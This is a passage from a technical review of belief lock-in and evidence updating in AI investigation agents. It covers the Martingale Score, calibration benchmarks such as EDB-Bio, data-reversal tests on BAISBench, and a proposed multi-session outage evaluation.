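A scaffold can avoid part of the police reviewer's dilemma by having a fresh session reach its own conclusion from the raw evidence. The new session learns the case without seeing the first agent's conclusion, and a program can compare the probabilities the two assign. This takes fewer resources than any other form of independent review, but the evidence passed to the new session may still be one-sided.

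Seegers, Kneissl and colleagues (2026), in *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses*, tested a more elaborate arrangement on software faults in driverless mining trucks. A fault report often includes the reporter's theory of the cause. Their system removes the theory from the description and gives it to one analyst, which must look for evidence for and against it. The other analysts are separate agent sessions that aren't given the theory. One builds a fault tree, which works back from the symptom to possible causes. Another identifies where and when the fault could have occurred but didn't. A third traces the code, and a fourth looks for recent changes that might have introduced the fault. The system then merges the analysts' hypotheses and ranks a hypothesis higher if several analysts reached it.

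The system named the faulty file among its top three hypotheses in 10 of 12 past incidents, and a single agent with the same model and tools did so in 8. The median cost per incident was $8.69 for the system and $0.94 for the single agent. A difference of two incidents could be chance, and Seegers and colleagues did not test a single agent with the larger budget.

Two cases illustrate why it is better to give a suggested cause to only some of the analysts than to discard it. In one, a truck had stopped at the edge of a ramp, and the person who reported the problem blamed its speed control. All three of the single agent's hypotheses followed that theory, and all were wrong. In the larger system, an analyst that had not seen the theory correctly found that briefly exceeding a speed limit had switched off the search for dangerous terrain. In the other case, only the analyst that had been given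 the reported theory found the correct explanation, so deleting the theory would have lost the answer.

Ranking by agreement put the correct explanation in the ramp case third, because only one analyst had found it. A hypothesis that one reviewer supports with a strong, checkable observation may be worth testing before one that three reviewers find plausible.

### Why copies of one model are not independent witnesses

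Agreement among analysts is even weaker evidence when they tend to make the same errors. Suppose an agent that has seen only the high memory use assigns a probability of 0.28 to the disk being at fault. It asks three analysts to read the full logs, and all three blame the disk. Each analyst had a 0.7 probability of blaming the disk if it was at fault and 0.2 if it wasn't, so each verdict against the disk has a likelihood ratio of 3.5.

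| How often the three analysts make one shared judgement | Combined likelihood ratio | Probability of the disk |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 43 | 0.94 |
| Half the time | 5.0 | 0.66 |
| Always | 3.5 | 0.58 |

The agent should pass the 0.9 threshold only if the analysts are fully independent. Copies of one model share their training and therefore many blind spots. Mehta and Datta's agent sometimes gave the same wrong answer in most of its runs. Using different methods probably reduces the overlap, but all the truck analysts used one model and started from the same summary of events, so they could all miss anything it left out. Using models from different developers should help more, though they may have been trained on much of the same text.

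Discussion can remove whatever independence reviewers still have. Like-minded people became more biased when they worked together, and pairs of AI agents deliberating as peers nearly always escalated in the investment experiment. Reviewers should therefore write down their probabilities before they see anyone else's. If their answers differ, the agent can find the piece of evidence they score differently, go back to the raw data, and choose a test for which they predict different results, which is a better way to settle the matter than a vote.

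Review is itself an imperfect check, and the earlier formula shows when it is worth the cost. If a review catches a share d of wrong conclusions, it pays for itself when

(1 − p) × d × W > C

If a conclusion has a 90% chance of being right, a one-hour review that catches half of all mistakes is worthwhile only if acting on a wrong conclusion would waste more than 20 hours. If the reviewer also wrongly overturns one in ten sound conclusions, wasting five hours each time, the break-even point rises to 29 hours.

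## Measuring lock-in from an agent's stated beliefs

To measure lock-in, a reviewer can label the steps in an agent's trace, compare how many of its tests conflict with its leading hypothesis and how many agree, or count the commitments that later evidence invalidates. A more direct approach is to record the probabilities the agent gives its hypotheses and check how they change as it works. Some of these checks don't require knowing the right answer, so a builder can run them on live investigations, but the builder first has to get the agent to state its probabilities.

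### Getting a probability out of an agent

The simplest way to measure lock-in is for the scaffold to ask the agent for the probability of every hypothesis after each tool result. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) did this with hypotheses from biology. Each model that answered in words used fewer than 100 distinct values in about 13,000 answers. With such coarse answers, an agent that says 0.65 before and after weak evidence may have changed its belief slightly or not at all. A model can also answer the same question differently on a second try, so some apparent changes are noise.

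Asking the agent for its beliefs may also affect the investigation. An agent that has written "leak 0.9" will see that number later, and models tend to be overconfident in their own answers when they can see them. A scaffold can avoid this by asking in a separate copy of the context and keeping the answer out of the agent's history.

A second model, called a judge, can also read the reasoning and estimate the belief, even from old traces. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, had GPT-4o give a probability before the first step of another model's reasoning and after each step. GPT-4o was prompted to give its own assessment as an independent observer, so the numbers reflect how convincing it found the reasoning, which may not match what the other model believed. Its ratings correlated at about 0.75 to 0.78 with those of other judge models, and at 0.88 and 0.72 with those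 of two people. This agreement shows that readers found similar reasoning convincing, but they could all have misjudged the model's belief in the same way.

A builder can also infer an agent's beliefs from its actions. Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains*, counted how often each option appeared in the batch of experiments an agent proposed. If four solvents are available and three of five experiments use the same one, its raw share is 0.60. They shrink this to 0.44 because five choices are weak evidence of a belief. This method can mislead because an agent may run an experiment to learn something rather than because it expects success. In the outage example, reading the disk log first can be sensible because it takes two minutes, even if the leak is more probable.

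Akke and colleagues also had a judge estimate the agents' beliefs from their reasoning, and these estimates correlated at 0.76 with the beliefs inferred from actions. The two measures are not independent, because the judge could often see which experiments the agent was about to choose. But the judge wasn't just copying those choices, since in 35% of batches an option it rated most probable did not appear in the batch.

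### What a rational agent cannot predict

A rational agent's beliefs should have the martingale property, however a builder obtains them. This means that its current belief equals the average of its possible future beliefs, weighted by their probabilities. If an agent's belief were 0.63 and it expected that belief to be 0.75 on average by evening, it would already have grounds for saying 0.75.

The rollback in the outage example shows how this works. Beforehand, the agent puts the leak at 0.63. It expects the errors to stop with probability 0.67, which would raise the leak to 0.89, and to persist with probability 0.33, which would lower it to 0.10. The average is

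0.67 × 0.89 + 0.33 × 0.10 = 0.63

A rational agent can sometimes predict which way its belief will probably move, but it should expect no change on average. This agent expects its belief to rise two times out of three, but the likely rise is small and the unlikely fall is large, so the expected change is zero. The common summary that a rational agent cannot predict which way its own belief will move is therefore slightly inaccurate.

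### The Martingale Score

If beliefs have this property, the starting belief should not help predict the change that follows. He and colleagues test this by fitting a straight line across many questions:

change in belief = constant + M × starting belief + error

The slope M is the Martingale Score. When it is positive, beliefs that start high tend to rise and beliefs that start low tend to fall, which He and colleagues call belief entrenchment. Here is a small example with four questions:

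| Starting belief | Change | Starting belief minus the mean of 0.5 | Product of the last two columns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −0.10 | −0.3 | 0.030 |
| 0.4 | −0.05 | −0.1 | 0.005 |
| 0.6 | +0.05 | +0.1 | 0.005 |
| 0.8 | +0.10 | +0.3 | 0.030 |

The changes average zero, so the slope M is 0.07 (the sum of the products) divided by 0.20 (the sum of the squares in the third column), or 0.35. A question that starts 0.1 higher tends to have a change that is 0.035 higher.

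He et al. calculated the score for six models from 2024 and 2025 on three tasks: forecasting real events, judging contentious claims from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, and deciding whether a conference should accept a paper, given its abstract and reviews. Each model either reasoned step by step or debated a copy of itself. The researchers gave it no special instruction, told it to consider that it might be wrong, or told it to argue only for its existing belief.

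The scores measure the drift per step of reasoning, so even a small one can add up. With step-by-step reasoning, 51 of the 54 scores were positive. Averaged over models and instructions, the published scores are:

| Kind of question | Step-by-step reasoning | Debate with a copy |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | 0.04 | −0.01 |
| Contentious claims | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| Paper decisions | 0.06 | 0.14 |

The worst subject therefore depends on the method, which may be why He and colleagues name contentious claims in their main text and paper decisions in their appendix. They report a higher average for step-by-step paper decisions, 0.086, but their individual scores average to that figure only if the minus signs are dropped. The highest single score was 0.25, for Llama 4 Maverick debating paper decisions after being told to consider that it might be wrong.

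Only DeepSeek R1 stood out from the other models, with significantly less entrenchment. In step-by-step forecasting, the average entrenchment score was 0.06 when models were told to argue for their existing belief, 0.03 with no instruction, and 0.02 when they were told to consider being wrong. The instructions had no consistent effect on the other two kinds of question. In paper decisions, three of the six models had negative scores when told to argue only for their existing belief, which is odd because that instruction should have produced the most entrenchment.

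In forecasting, combinations of model, instruction and method with Martingale Scores further from zero were less accurate, as measured by the Brier score. This is the average squared gap between a forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), so lower is better, and always answering 0.5 scores 0.25. Step-by-step forecasts were slightly better than always answering 0.5 when the Martingale Score was zero, but worse when it was 0.04.

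He and colleagues ignored the sign of the Martingale Score in this comparison, so the result links poor forecasts to predictable changes in belief in general, not to entrenchment specifically. They found no such link for paper decisions. The link in forecasting held after they allowed for differences between models and instructions, but some other weakness in the reasoning could still have caused both the predictable changes and the poor forecasts.

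### What the slope can hide

A positive slope can come from first guesses that are too close to 0.5. Suppose the evidence in two cases justifies beliefs of 0.2 and 0.8. An agent first guesses 0.35 and 0.65, then reasons its way to 0.2 and 0.8. The low belief fell by 0.15 and the high one rose by 0.15, so M is 1, even though both final beliefs are exactly right. The agent violated the martingale property because its first guesses were wrong, and its reasoning corrected them. Some of this may have happened in the study, since He and colleagues observed a small tendency for reasoning to move beliefs towards the truth.

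Noise in the measured starting belief pushes the slope the other way. If a true belief of 0.6 happens to read as 0.7, the next reading will probably be lower, and this looks like a change of mind. For a rational agent, Akke and colleagues show that the measured slope tends towards

−σ² / (V + σ²)

where V is the variance of the true starting beliefs and σ² is the variance of the measurement error. The four starting beliefs in the table have a variance of 0.05. With a typical error of 0.1, σ² is 0.01 and a rational agent would appear to have a slope of −0.17. An agent whose true slope is 0.35 would appear to have one of about 0.13. Independent errors of this kind therefore can't explain the positive scores, and the true slopes may be higher.

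Akke and colleagues remove this bias by using each belief's previous reading to predict the change, because the error in that reading is unrelated to the errors in the two later ones. In 300 simulated investigations by a rational agent with noisy readings, the slope was −0.035 without the correction and 0.002 with it. The correction fails if errors carry over from one reading to the next, as they would with a judge that consistently overrates one hypothesis.

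The choice of test cases also affects the slope. A rational agent expects its beliefs not to change on average, but it may be wrong about the cases it will meet. If a tester picks mostly incidents where the obvious cause is not the real one, an agent that starts by favouring the obvious cause will tend to lower its high beliefs. Its slope will be negative even if it handles every piece of evidence correctly.

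The Martingale Score's biggest gap as a measure of lock-in is that an agent that never changes its mind gets a perfect score. If the agent keeps its probability for the leak at 0.63 whatever it reads, every change is zero and so is the slope. The score detects beliefs that drift further in the direction they already lean, but not beliefs that fail to respond to evidence. Detecting those requires evidence strong enough to show that the agent should have changed its belief.

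The score also applies only to a set of cases. An agent whose confidence rises from 0.6 to 0.9 in one investigation may be entrenched or may have found good evidence, and a builder can't tell which from the slope. The builder can use the score to compare two scaffolds over several hundred incidents, but not to flag an individual agent while it is running.

### Comparing each update with what turned out to be true

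When the answers are known, a builder can check whether updates were the right size. Igoe and colleagues do this with the weight of evidence, which measures an update by how much it multiplies the odds:

w = 10 × log₁₀(odds after ÷ odds before)

In the outage example, high memory use multiplies the odds on the leak by 1.125, which is a weight of about +0.5 decibans. The failed rollback divides the odds by 16, which is a weight of −12 decibans. These weights don't depend on the agent's starting probability, so two agents with different starting beliefs should give the same evidence the same weight.

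Their benchmark, EDB-Bio, contains 96,000 training cases and a separate test set. The cases cover the effects of drugs on gene activity in cancer cells, the genes that cancer cells need to survive, and links between genetic variants and human traits. In each case, the model reads a hypothesis, such as "drug D raises the activity of gene G in cell line C", followed by up to 16 results from related experiments. An experiment that directly tested the hypothesis determines whether it is true, but the model is never shown that experiment. Half of the hypotheses in the test set are true.

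Igoe and colleagues group the updates by weight to check their size. For each group, they compare the odds that the hypothesis was true with the same odds after near-zero updates from a similar starting belief. If a group of updates multiplied a model's odds by 10 (10 decibans), but the odds that the hypotheses were true were only 2.5 times higher than after near-zero updates (4 decibans), the calibration slope is 0.4. A slope of 1 means the updates are the right size on average, a lower slope means the model overreacts, and a higher slope means it underreacts.

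Every model tested had a slope below 1. The lowest was 0.13, for the small open model Qwen3 answering without reasoning, so its updates were about eight times too large. The two frontier models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, had slopes somewhere between 0.13 and 0.89.

Part of this overreaction may be noise. The generative models gave only one sampled answer at each point, and random variation between answers can look like a change in belief that the evidence doesn't justify. But one of the trained models described below always gives the same answer to the same input and still had a slope of only 0.41, so noise can't explain all of the overreaction. The method drops updates of exactly zero, so it too can't detect an agent that never changes its stated belief.

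The frontier models also gave probabilities that were too low overall, which Igoe and colleagues call underconfidence. The Brier scores were 0.288 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.277 for Claude Opus 5, worse than always answering 0.5. Yet each model gave a true hypothesis a higher probability than a false one about three times out of four. The main problem was therefore the scale of the probabilities, and a simple adjustment fitted to known outcomes improved the scores to 0.206 and 0.200. The low probabilities may have been partly reasonable, because the researchers balanced true and false hypotheses in the test set, but the original data are unbalanced. Telling the models to start from 0.5 improved their calibration slightly but made them worse at ranking true hypotheses above false ones.

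Order had very little effect on the frontier models' stated beliefs. Igoe and colleagues varied the position of one compelling result among ten. GPT-5.6 Sol's belief did not differ measurably, and Claude Opus 5's was 0.27 decibans lower when the result came first, a change of about 6% in the odds. This is mild evidence against anchoring on whatever comes first. But the models only read a list and hadn't named a culprit or written any notes, so the test doesn't rule out anchoring on a leading hypothesis in a long investigation.

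On the drug experiments, Claude Opus 5 instead gave too much weight to broad summaries relative to specific measurements that bore more directly on the hypothesis. An agent that reads many summaries of its own work might make a similar mistake, though the benchmark doesn't test this.

### Training models to state accurate probabilities

Igoe and colleagues then trained Qwen3 with proper scoring rules, under which a forecaster gets its best expected score only by stating the probability it actually believes. The Brier score is one such rule, and lower scores are better. A forecaster that believes 0.7 and says 0.7 expects a score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If it says 0.9 instead, it expects 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25.

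The trained models are called Ibis0. One version states a probability in words, another reasons before answering, and a third, the classifier, outputs a number directly.

| Model | Brier score | Ranks a true hypothesis above a false one | Calibration slope | Effect of seeing a result first, in decibans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, without reasoning | 0.334 | 66% | 0.13 | +0.69 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.288 | 74% | Between 0.13 and 0.89 | −0.03 |
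| Claude Opus 5 | 0.277 | 75% | Between 0.13 and 0.89 | −0.27 |
| Ibis0, in words without reasoning | 0.193 | 77% | 0.89 | +0.18 |
| Ibis0, classifier | 0.177 | 82% | 0.41 | +1.01 |

The classifier made the best forecasts, but it still overreacted and was the model most affected by order. A builder who checks only the accuracy of final answers could therefore miss serious faults in how an agent updates its beliefs.

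When Igoe and colleagues trained a classifier on two of the three fields and tested it on the other, it kept 58% to 86% of the improvement in calibration but almost none of the improvement in telling true hypotheses from false ones. The calibration improvement may have carried over only because half of the hypotheses in every field were true. So training an agent this way on biology might not improve the probabilities it states about servers.

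The researchers also used Ibis0 to choose experiments. Given a hypothesis and 16 experiments with hidden results, the system simulated possible results and picked the experiment with the highest expected information gain. Its first choice yielded 0.155 bits on average, compared with 0.062 for the best frontier model, which was asked directly which experiment to run, and 0.023 for a random choice. The claim that the trained system is about 2.5 times as efficient comes from the first two figures.

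That figure probably overstates how well the system did. The Ibis0 classifier supplied the beliefs used to choose experiments and also measured how much information each choice yielded, so the system was optimizing the same quantity it was scored on. Belief in the right answer grew only slightly faster with the system than with Claude Opus 5. Ibis0 also did no better than the other models when the researchers simply asked it to choose, so the benefit depended on calculating the expected information gain. The researchers didn't try that calculation with any frontier model, so it is unclear how much Ibis0's better probabilities contributed.

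### Agents that choose their own experiments

Akke and colleagues studied agents that gathered their own evidence, whereas the models in EDB-Bio's belief tests read evidence that someone else had selected. Five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, searched for the best protein variant, chemical reaction or material over ten rounds. In each round, the agent proposed three to ten experiments, and a program looked up the real results. The researchers then applied the martingale test, with the correction for noise, to the beliefs from about 13,500 reasoning traces.

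The slopes were negative, so high beliefs tended to fall and low ones to rise. Akke and colleagues interpret this as overreaction to new data. The result held when they removed the chemical names and when they replaced the whole task with meaningless labels such as car brands and trees. Beliefs moved about three times as much after the first results as later.

A second test gave the same result. It compares how much a belief moves in total with how much its uncertainty falls, and the two should be equal on average for a rational agent. A belief that often swings from 0.5 to 0.9 and back, for example, moves a lot without becoming more certain. The agents' beliefs moved more than the fall in their uncertainty justified.

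Still, overconfident first guesses can also produce a negative slope, and underconfident ones a positive slope. If an agent says 0.8 when it should say 0.6, good evidence will tend to lower its estimate, so the slope will be negative even if the agent handles that evidence perfectly. Akke and colleagues found that the beliefs were overconfident, but couldn't tell how much of the overconfidence came from the agents and how much from the judge. Beliefs inferred from actions also gave a negative slope, but an agent that tries new options to learn about them will seem to change its mind even when it hasn't.

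The agents seemed much less open-minded in their choice of experiments than in their stated beliefs. They mentioned exploring in 92% of their reasoning traces, but they proposed experiments close to ones they had already run. Most of the standard statistical methods explored more widely. When the researchers removed the list of past results from the prompt and gave the agent access to the data only through a statistical tool, it explored more. It isn't clear whether this improved the final results.

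An agent can therefore overreact to the first few results and then keep searching near them. This behavior looks like lock-in, although a test of the agent's beliefs would show that it revises them too much.

### Reasoning alone and reading new data

He and colleagues found that models' beliefs drift in the direction they already lean, while the other two studies found that models overreact to evidence. Both findings could be right, because the model in the first study reasoned about a question without receiving anything new, whereas the models in the other two kept receiving results. Akke and colleagues similarly suggest that models entrench when they have strong prior ideas and no data, and overreact when data arrives.

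One possible mechanism is that models treat every new piece of text as fresh evidence, including text they wrote themselves. When a model reasons alone, most of its arguments support the view it started with, so its belief in that view grows stronger. When it reads a log, it gives the log too much weight instead. Entrenchment would then also be an overreaction, to evidence the model has already counted. No experiment here tested this conjecture, though it fits the finding by Kumaran and colleagues that a model can stick too closely to its own answer when that answer is visible and still change it too easily when criticized.

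The slopes could also differ because the studies used different models, up to two years apart, and different ways of measuring beliefs. The positive slopes could come from underconfident first guesses and the negative slopes from overconfident ones, even if there is no difference between reasoning and reading.

A builder could test this by recording an agent's beliefs just before and just after each tool result, then measuring separate slopes for the changes during reasoning and the changes caused by new data. If the conjecture is right, an agent investigating an outage would gradually become more confident in the leak as it reasons, then shift too far towards the disk when it opens the disk log. Averaging over the whole run could hide both faults.

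### Comparing the internal states of repeated runs

Mehta and Datta compare internal activations across repeated runs, which is a way to look for early settling without asking the agent about its beliefs. They score each pair of runs by cosine similarity, which is 1 when the two lists of activation values point in exactly the same direction.

This can serve as an early warning that an agent's runs will vary. With three partial runs per question, a monitor could tell a very stable question from a very unstable one about 81% of the time, and with ten runs about 97%. These figures exclude the middle 60% of questions, which are the hardest to classify. The link between similar activations and stable runs also appeared in two other open models and on a second set of questions.

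But the measure doesn't distinguish correct answers from consistently wrong ones. It also didn't predict stability on the harder half of the questions, where the correlation was −0.02, compared with −0.57 on the easier half.

A simpler measure, the overlap in the text that different runs had retrieved, predicted variation between runs better than the activations did, with a correlation of −0.63 compared with −0.35. A builder can measure this overlap without access to the model's internals. If several runs have read the same few files, it would be better to send the next run to a source none of them has opened.

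## Building an evaluation that changes the evidence

Suppose an agent investigates the outage and correctly blames the disk. It may have worked this out from the disk log, or it may have suspected the disk from the start and would have blamed it whatever the log contained. To find out which, a builder has to run the agent again on different evidence.

### Why one run is not enough

Zhang and Li (2026), in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, prove this with a short argument. For any run in which an agent reads data and gives an answer, a second agent could take the same steps on the same data and give the same answer. The two agents could still differ in that only one of them would change its answer if the data were reversed. A judge who sees only the original run has the same trace, answer and answer key for both agents, so the judge must give them the same score.

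The argument holds unless the trace shows that the agent never opened the data, in which case the answer can't have depended on them. But most agents do open the data, and an agent can run a sensible analysis and still report what it already believed.

Stated probabilities have the same problem. *Same Answer, Different Future* describes models that make the same predictions now but respond differently to the same new evidence, depending on how they learned what they know. In the larger open models, a stated count of 64 observations carried up to five times the weight of the full record. An agent that reads "0.63" in a note may therefore revise that number more or less than one that calculated it from the logs.

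### Three versions of the same data

Zhang and Li took multiple-choice questions from BAISBench, a benchmark in which agents analyse gene activity in individual cells. A single statistic was enough to answer 22 of its 193 questions. The data did not support the official answer to four of those, which left 18.

They then edited the data files for each question in three ways, leaving the evidence intact, withdrawing it or reversing it. They had fixed the statistic in advance, and they recalculated it on every file to check that each edit had worked. One question asked which gene marks a type of blood-vessel cell in a hamstring tendon. The agents made 16 runs on each version:

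| Version | Edit | Answer the data support | What the agents answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | None | PECAM1 | PECAM1 in all 16 runs |
| Intact | Shuffled the cells and genes, renamed the labels | PECAM1 | PECAM1 in all 16 runs |
| Withdrawn | Deleted PECAM1 | None | PECAM1 in all 16 runs, though three said the data could not decide |
| Reversed | Swapped the values of PECAM1 and PAX7 | PAX7 | PECAM1 in 11 runs, PAX7 in five |

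In one run on the withdrawn version, Claude Opus 5.5 remarked that PECAM1 was missing from the data, then chose it as "the only option left". Zhang and Li call this noticing without acting, meaning that the agent observes a change in the evidence but its answer doesn't reflect it. An agent does the same thing when it writes "errors persist after rollback" in its notes and keeps blaming the release.

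An agent gets credit in the last column below only if it answered the original question correctly, changed its answer or flagged the problem when the evidence was missing, and switched its answer when the evidence was reversed.

| Model | Correct with the data | Correct without any data | Followed reversed evidence | Correct and responsive to both changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 98% | 85% | 59% | 35% |
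| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 89% | 52% | 31% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 87% | 74% | 72% | 56% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 81% | 65% | 33% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 94% | 80% | 63% | 35% |

On average, the Claude agents were 95% accurate with the data, 83% without any, and 41% by the stricter standard. Haiku, the least accurate model, did best on the stricter standard, partly because it often changed its answer after a withdrawal without saying anything was missing. Chance variation between runs explains little of the drop, since the agents gave the same answer 98% of the time on the intact versions.

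Part of the failure on withdrawn evidence comes from the question format. In 35% of these runs, the Claude agents said the data were not enough to determine the answer, but in 84% of those runs they still chose the original answer because the question required a choice. When Zhang and Li added the option "the provided data are insufficient", the credit agents earned for the original answer fell by more than half.

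To test whether prior knowledge was competing with the data, Zhang and Li replaced the gene names with meaningless codes in ten of the tasks. Accuracy without data fell from 87% to 27%, close to guessing, while accuracy with the data hardly changed. With the names hidden, agents followed reversed evidence in 93% of runs, up from 58%. They could evidently analyse the reversed data, but familiar names had often kept them from acting on the result.

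Keeping the old answer is sometimes reasonable. A biologist who knows that PECAM1 marks these cells might well suspect a labelling error in a file that contradicts this. But in most runs where the agent kept the old answer, it never mentioned a conflict, and agents followed reversals only slightly more often (67%) when the reversals looked biologically ordinary. The 41% figure therefore measures how far answers depend on the supplied data, which is not quite the same as how often agents reason well. Each run also started fresh, so the competing belief came from training. A test of lock-in needs a belief that the agent picks up during the investigation.

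### What existing tests of belief revision cover

Several benchmarks test whether a model revises its answer when it should, mostly in a few short steps. In the Belief-R benchmark from *Belief Revision* (2024), Wilie, Cahyawijaya and colleagues ask a question, add one premise and ask again, so the model must either update its conclusion or keep it. *DeltaLogic* (2026) makes small edits to premises and finds that small models may wrongly keep the old answer, give an uncertain one or switch when they shouldn't. *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* (2026) examines cases where one piece of support is removed but the remaining evidence still justifies the answer. An outage test needs such cases too, because losing one reason to suspect the disk does not show that the disk is healthy.

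BeliefTrack, the benchmark that Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) describe in *When Should Models Change Their Minds?*, follows beliefs over more turns. A model plays a version of Wason's number game or diagnoses a faulty circuit, and a program works out which hypotheses fit the evidence at each turn. The benchmark counts three failures:

- Failed Stay: the model changes its list of hypotheses although the new evidence adds nothing.
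- Failed Update: the model does not revise the list properly after a correction to earlier evidence.
- Failed Isolation: an irrelevant remark, such as an appeal to authority, makes the model get wrong what it otherwise gets right.

Qwen3.5-9B failed on 47%, 60% and 84% of number-game cases respectively. These rates are higher than the failure rate of a single run because a case counts as failed if any of its three runs fails. If the runs were independent, a failure rate of 19% per run would produce the 47%.

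Failed Updates became more common as the gap between the faulty evidence and its correction grew, so long investigations may be especially vulnerable. Telling Qwen3.5-9B to track its beliefs carefully raised its Failed Updates in the number game from 60% to 69%. Training it with rewards for correct beliefs cut them to 8%, and the same training lowered them in the circuit task from 63% to 21%. But in these tests the model receives a complete list of hypotheses, the evidence is certain, and corrections are labeled, none of which is true in a real outage.

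*BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) tests models on uncertain evidence. In its simplest task, a model watches 100 flips of a biased coin and predicts the next one. If every bias was equally likely at the start, the correct probability of heads after h heads in t flips is (h + 1)/(t + 2), so eight heads in ten flips give 0.75. The smaller of the seven models often stayed too close to 0.5, and the larger ones often went too far towards 0 or 1. In a film-rating task, larger models were better at inferring a user's type but not reliably better at predicting that user's ratings, so a model that forms a correct belief may not use it. These were open models of up to 70 billion parameters, and each test took place within a single conversation.

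Bezerra and Yamazaki (2026), in *A Benchmark and Layered Evaluation Protocol for Evidence-Grounded Shared Belief Updating*, include weak contrary reports that should lower a belief without reversing it. Robots and sensors report whether a piece of equipment is working, and their reliability varies. The benchmark calculates the chance that a report is right as

0.5 + (stated confidence − 0.5) × reliability

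A sensor that claims 90% confidence but has a reliability of 0.25 is therefore right only 60% of the time.

With three of the four main ways of presenting the evidence, a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell to between 20% and 25% after the third report, which is usually the one that tests the belief. It recovered to between 62% and 81% after the fourth. A test that scored only the final answer would have missed the drop, and an agent that held the wrong belief after the third report might already have replaced a healthy disk.

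Only *BeliefShift* (Myakala, Agrawal and Manche, 2026) covers many sessions, with 2,400 simulated histories of 10 to 50 sessions each. The model's task is to track a user's changing opinions on subjects such as health and politics, so *BeliefShift* does not test whether the model revises its own hypothesis.

Myakala and colleagues report that models good at following real changes, such as GPT-4o, were worse at resisting drift. Their drift score is doubtful, however, because it compares the direction of the model's change with the direction of the user's true change in sessions where the user's belief should not have changed. Another of their measures is worth borrowing. It takes how often a model updates in sessions with new evidence and subtracts how often it updates in sessions without any.

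### Changing the order of the evidence

*Do LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* (Feng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) used 1,050 medical cases to test whether the order of the evidence matters, which it should not under Bayes' rule. Nine models saw about 26 observations per case, one at a time, and could wait or give a final diagnosis after each one. Reordering the observations that came before the point of sufficient evidence changed the outcome in 29% to 53% of comparisons, depending on the model. When a model reached that point in both orders, its beliefs were usually very similar, but its decisions often differed.

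Some of this may be random variation or sensitivity to any change in the text. Feng and colleagues also inserted either a repeated observation or an irrelevant sentence. Neither added information, yet the next response differed between the two versions in 5.5% to 34.4% of comparisons. A test of order therefore needs repeated runs in the same order as a baseline.

The study also added misleading evidence early, just before there was enough evidence for a diagnosis, or just after. Early strong evidence for a wrong diagnosis lowered final accuracy by up to 26.7 points more than weak evidence did. Part of this effect is reasonable, because a rational doctor would also give the wrong diagnosis more weight after seeing evidence for it. To identify overreaction, a test has to specify how much the evidence should change the belief.

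The timing of a piece of evidence is also easy to confuse with the amount of evidence that follows it. Lei and Cooper (2026), in *Elicitation Matters*, asked models to estimate a curve from a few points and inserted one contradictory point midway or late. The models recovered less from the late one, which Lei and Cooper attribute to the smaller number of supportive points after it. In *Ask WhAI* (2025), a simulated paediatrician's belief scores depended on the order in which it consulted specialists.

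### A rule that stops working

An agent may also have to give up a hypothesis that it has tested and found correct. *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (Alderete, Benthall and colleagues, 2026) creates this situation with a machine that turns on when certain objects are on it. At first it needs objects A and B together. After a set number of successes, the rule silently changes, and in the hardest version the machine then needs C, D and E.

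They compared a basic agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.5 with two others. One worked through four stages (explore, combine, evaluate and verify), and the other did the same but also had a monitor to detect when a rule stopped working. Each agent made 50 runs.

| Agent | Correct overall | Answered after the change but before seeing any sign of it | Correct after seeing evidence of the new rule |
|---|---|---|---|
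| Basic | 70% | 7 of 50 | 22 of 30 |
| Four stages | 68% | 14 of 50 | 31 of 33 |
| Four stages and a monitor | 90% | 3 of 50 | 41 of 43 |

In the remaining runs, the agent answered before the rule changed and was correct.

Every agent that submitted the old rule had stopped before seeing evidence of the new one, so it had no reason to revise. This is early commitment rather than lock-in, and a score based only on final answers would not distinguish the two.

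The game makes revision easy because the machine's response is always reliable. In another version, the right objects turned the machine on only 70% of the time, and all three agents scored between 73% and 77%. The monitor also gave its agent a strong hint by adding an instruction that began "The causal rule appears to have changed." The researchers wrote that instruction with this kind of change in mind, so the 90% may not carry over to a change nobody anticipated.

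### A proposed multi-session test

**The following design is a proposal, and it is untested.** Each case is a simulated outage with a known fault. An agent investigates for six sessions. The same case appears in several arms, as follows:

| What varies | Versions |
|---|---|
| First lead | Neutral ("find out why requests are failing"), correct ("the disk looks likely") or wrong ("Monday's release looks likely") |
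| Origin of the hypothesis | The agent forms it in session 1, or inherits it in another investigator's notes |
| Timing of the strong evidence | The result of the failed rollback arrives in session 2 or session 4 |

Combining these gives twelve arms. In session 1, every agent sees the same weak observations, with those that fit its lead first, except in the neutral arms, where the order is random. The agent then writes its notes. In the inherited arms, a fresh agent receives the same observations and a copy of those notes, attributed to a colleague. This keeps the text the same and changes only who wrote it.

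Some agents will not adopt the wrong lead. The analysis should still count them in their assigned arm and report their number, because dropping them would leave only the most suggestible agents. The seeded starting beliefs in the DeepRewind tests were similar to a wrong lead, but this design also varies the evidence that follows.

The scaffold shows every agent the rollback result and accepts no final answer before session 6, so no agent can finish before seeing the contrary evidence. The other sessions supply routine observations that are about equally probable under every cause. The builder scores each run two sessions after the rollback result and again at the end, to keep the comparison of early and late evidence fair.

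Some cases should reverse the evidence, so that the errors stop after the rollback and the release is to blame. Otherwise, an agent could do well by distrusting any suggestion about the release. Before any agent runs, a program should check each version with a fixed rule, such as comparing error rates before and after the rollback.

**A further arm tests for overreaction.** The agent starts with the correct lead, the disk, and receives a weak report that the disk is healthy instead of the rollback result. The report could come from the unreliable sensor described above, which is right 60% of the time, giving a likelihood ratio of 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. An agent that gives the disk a probability of 0.80 should therefore lower it to 0.73 and keep the disk as its leading hypothesis. Strong evidence against the disk, with a likelihood ratio of 16, would lower the probability to 0.20. Matching runs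 without the report show how often agents drop the correct cause anyway.

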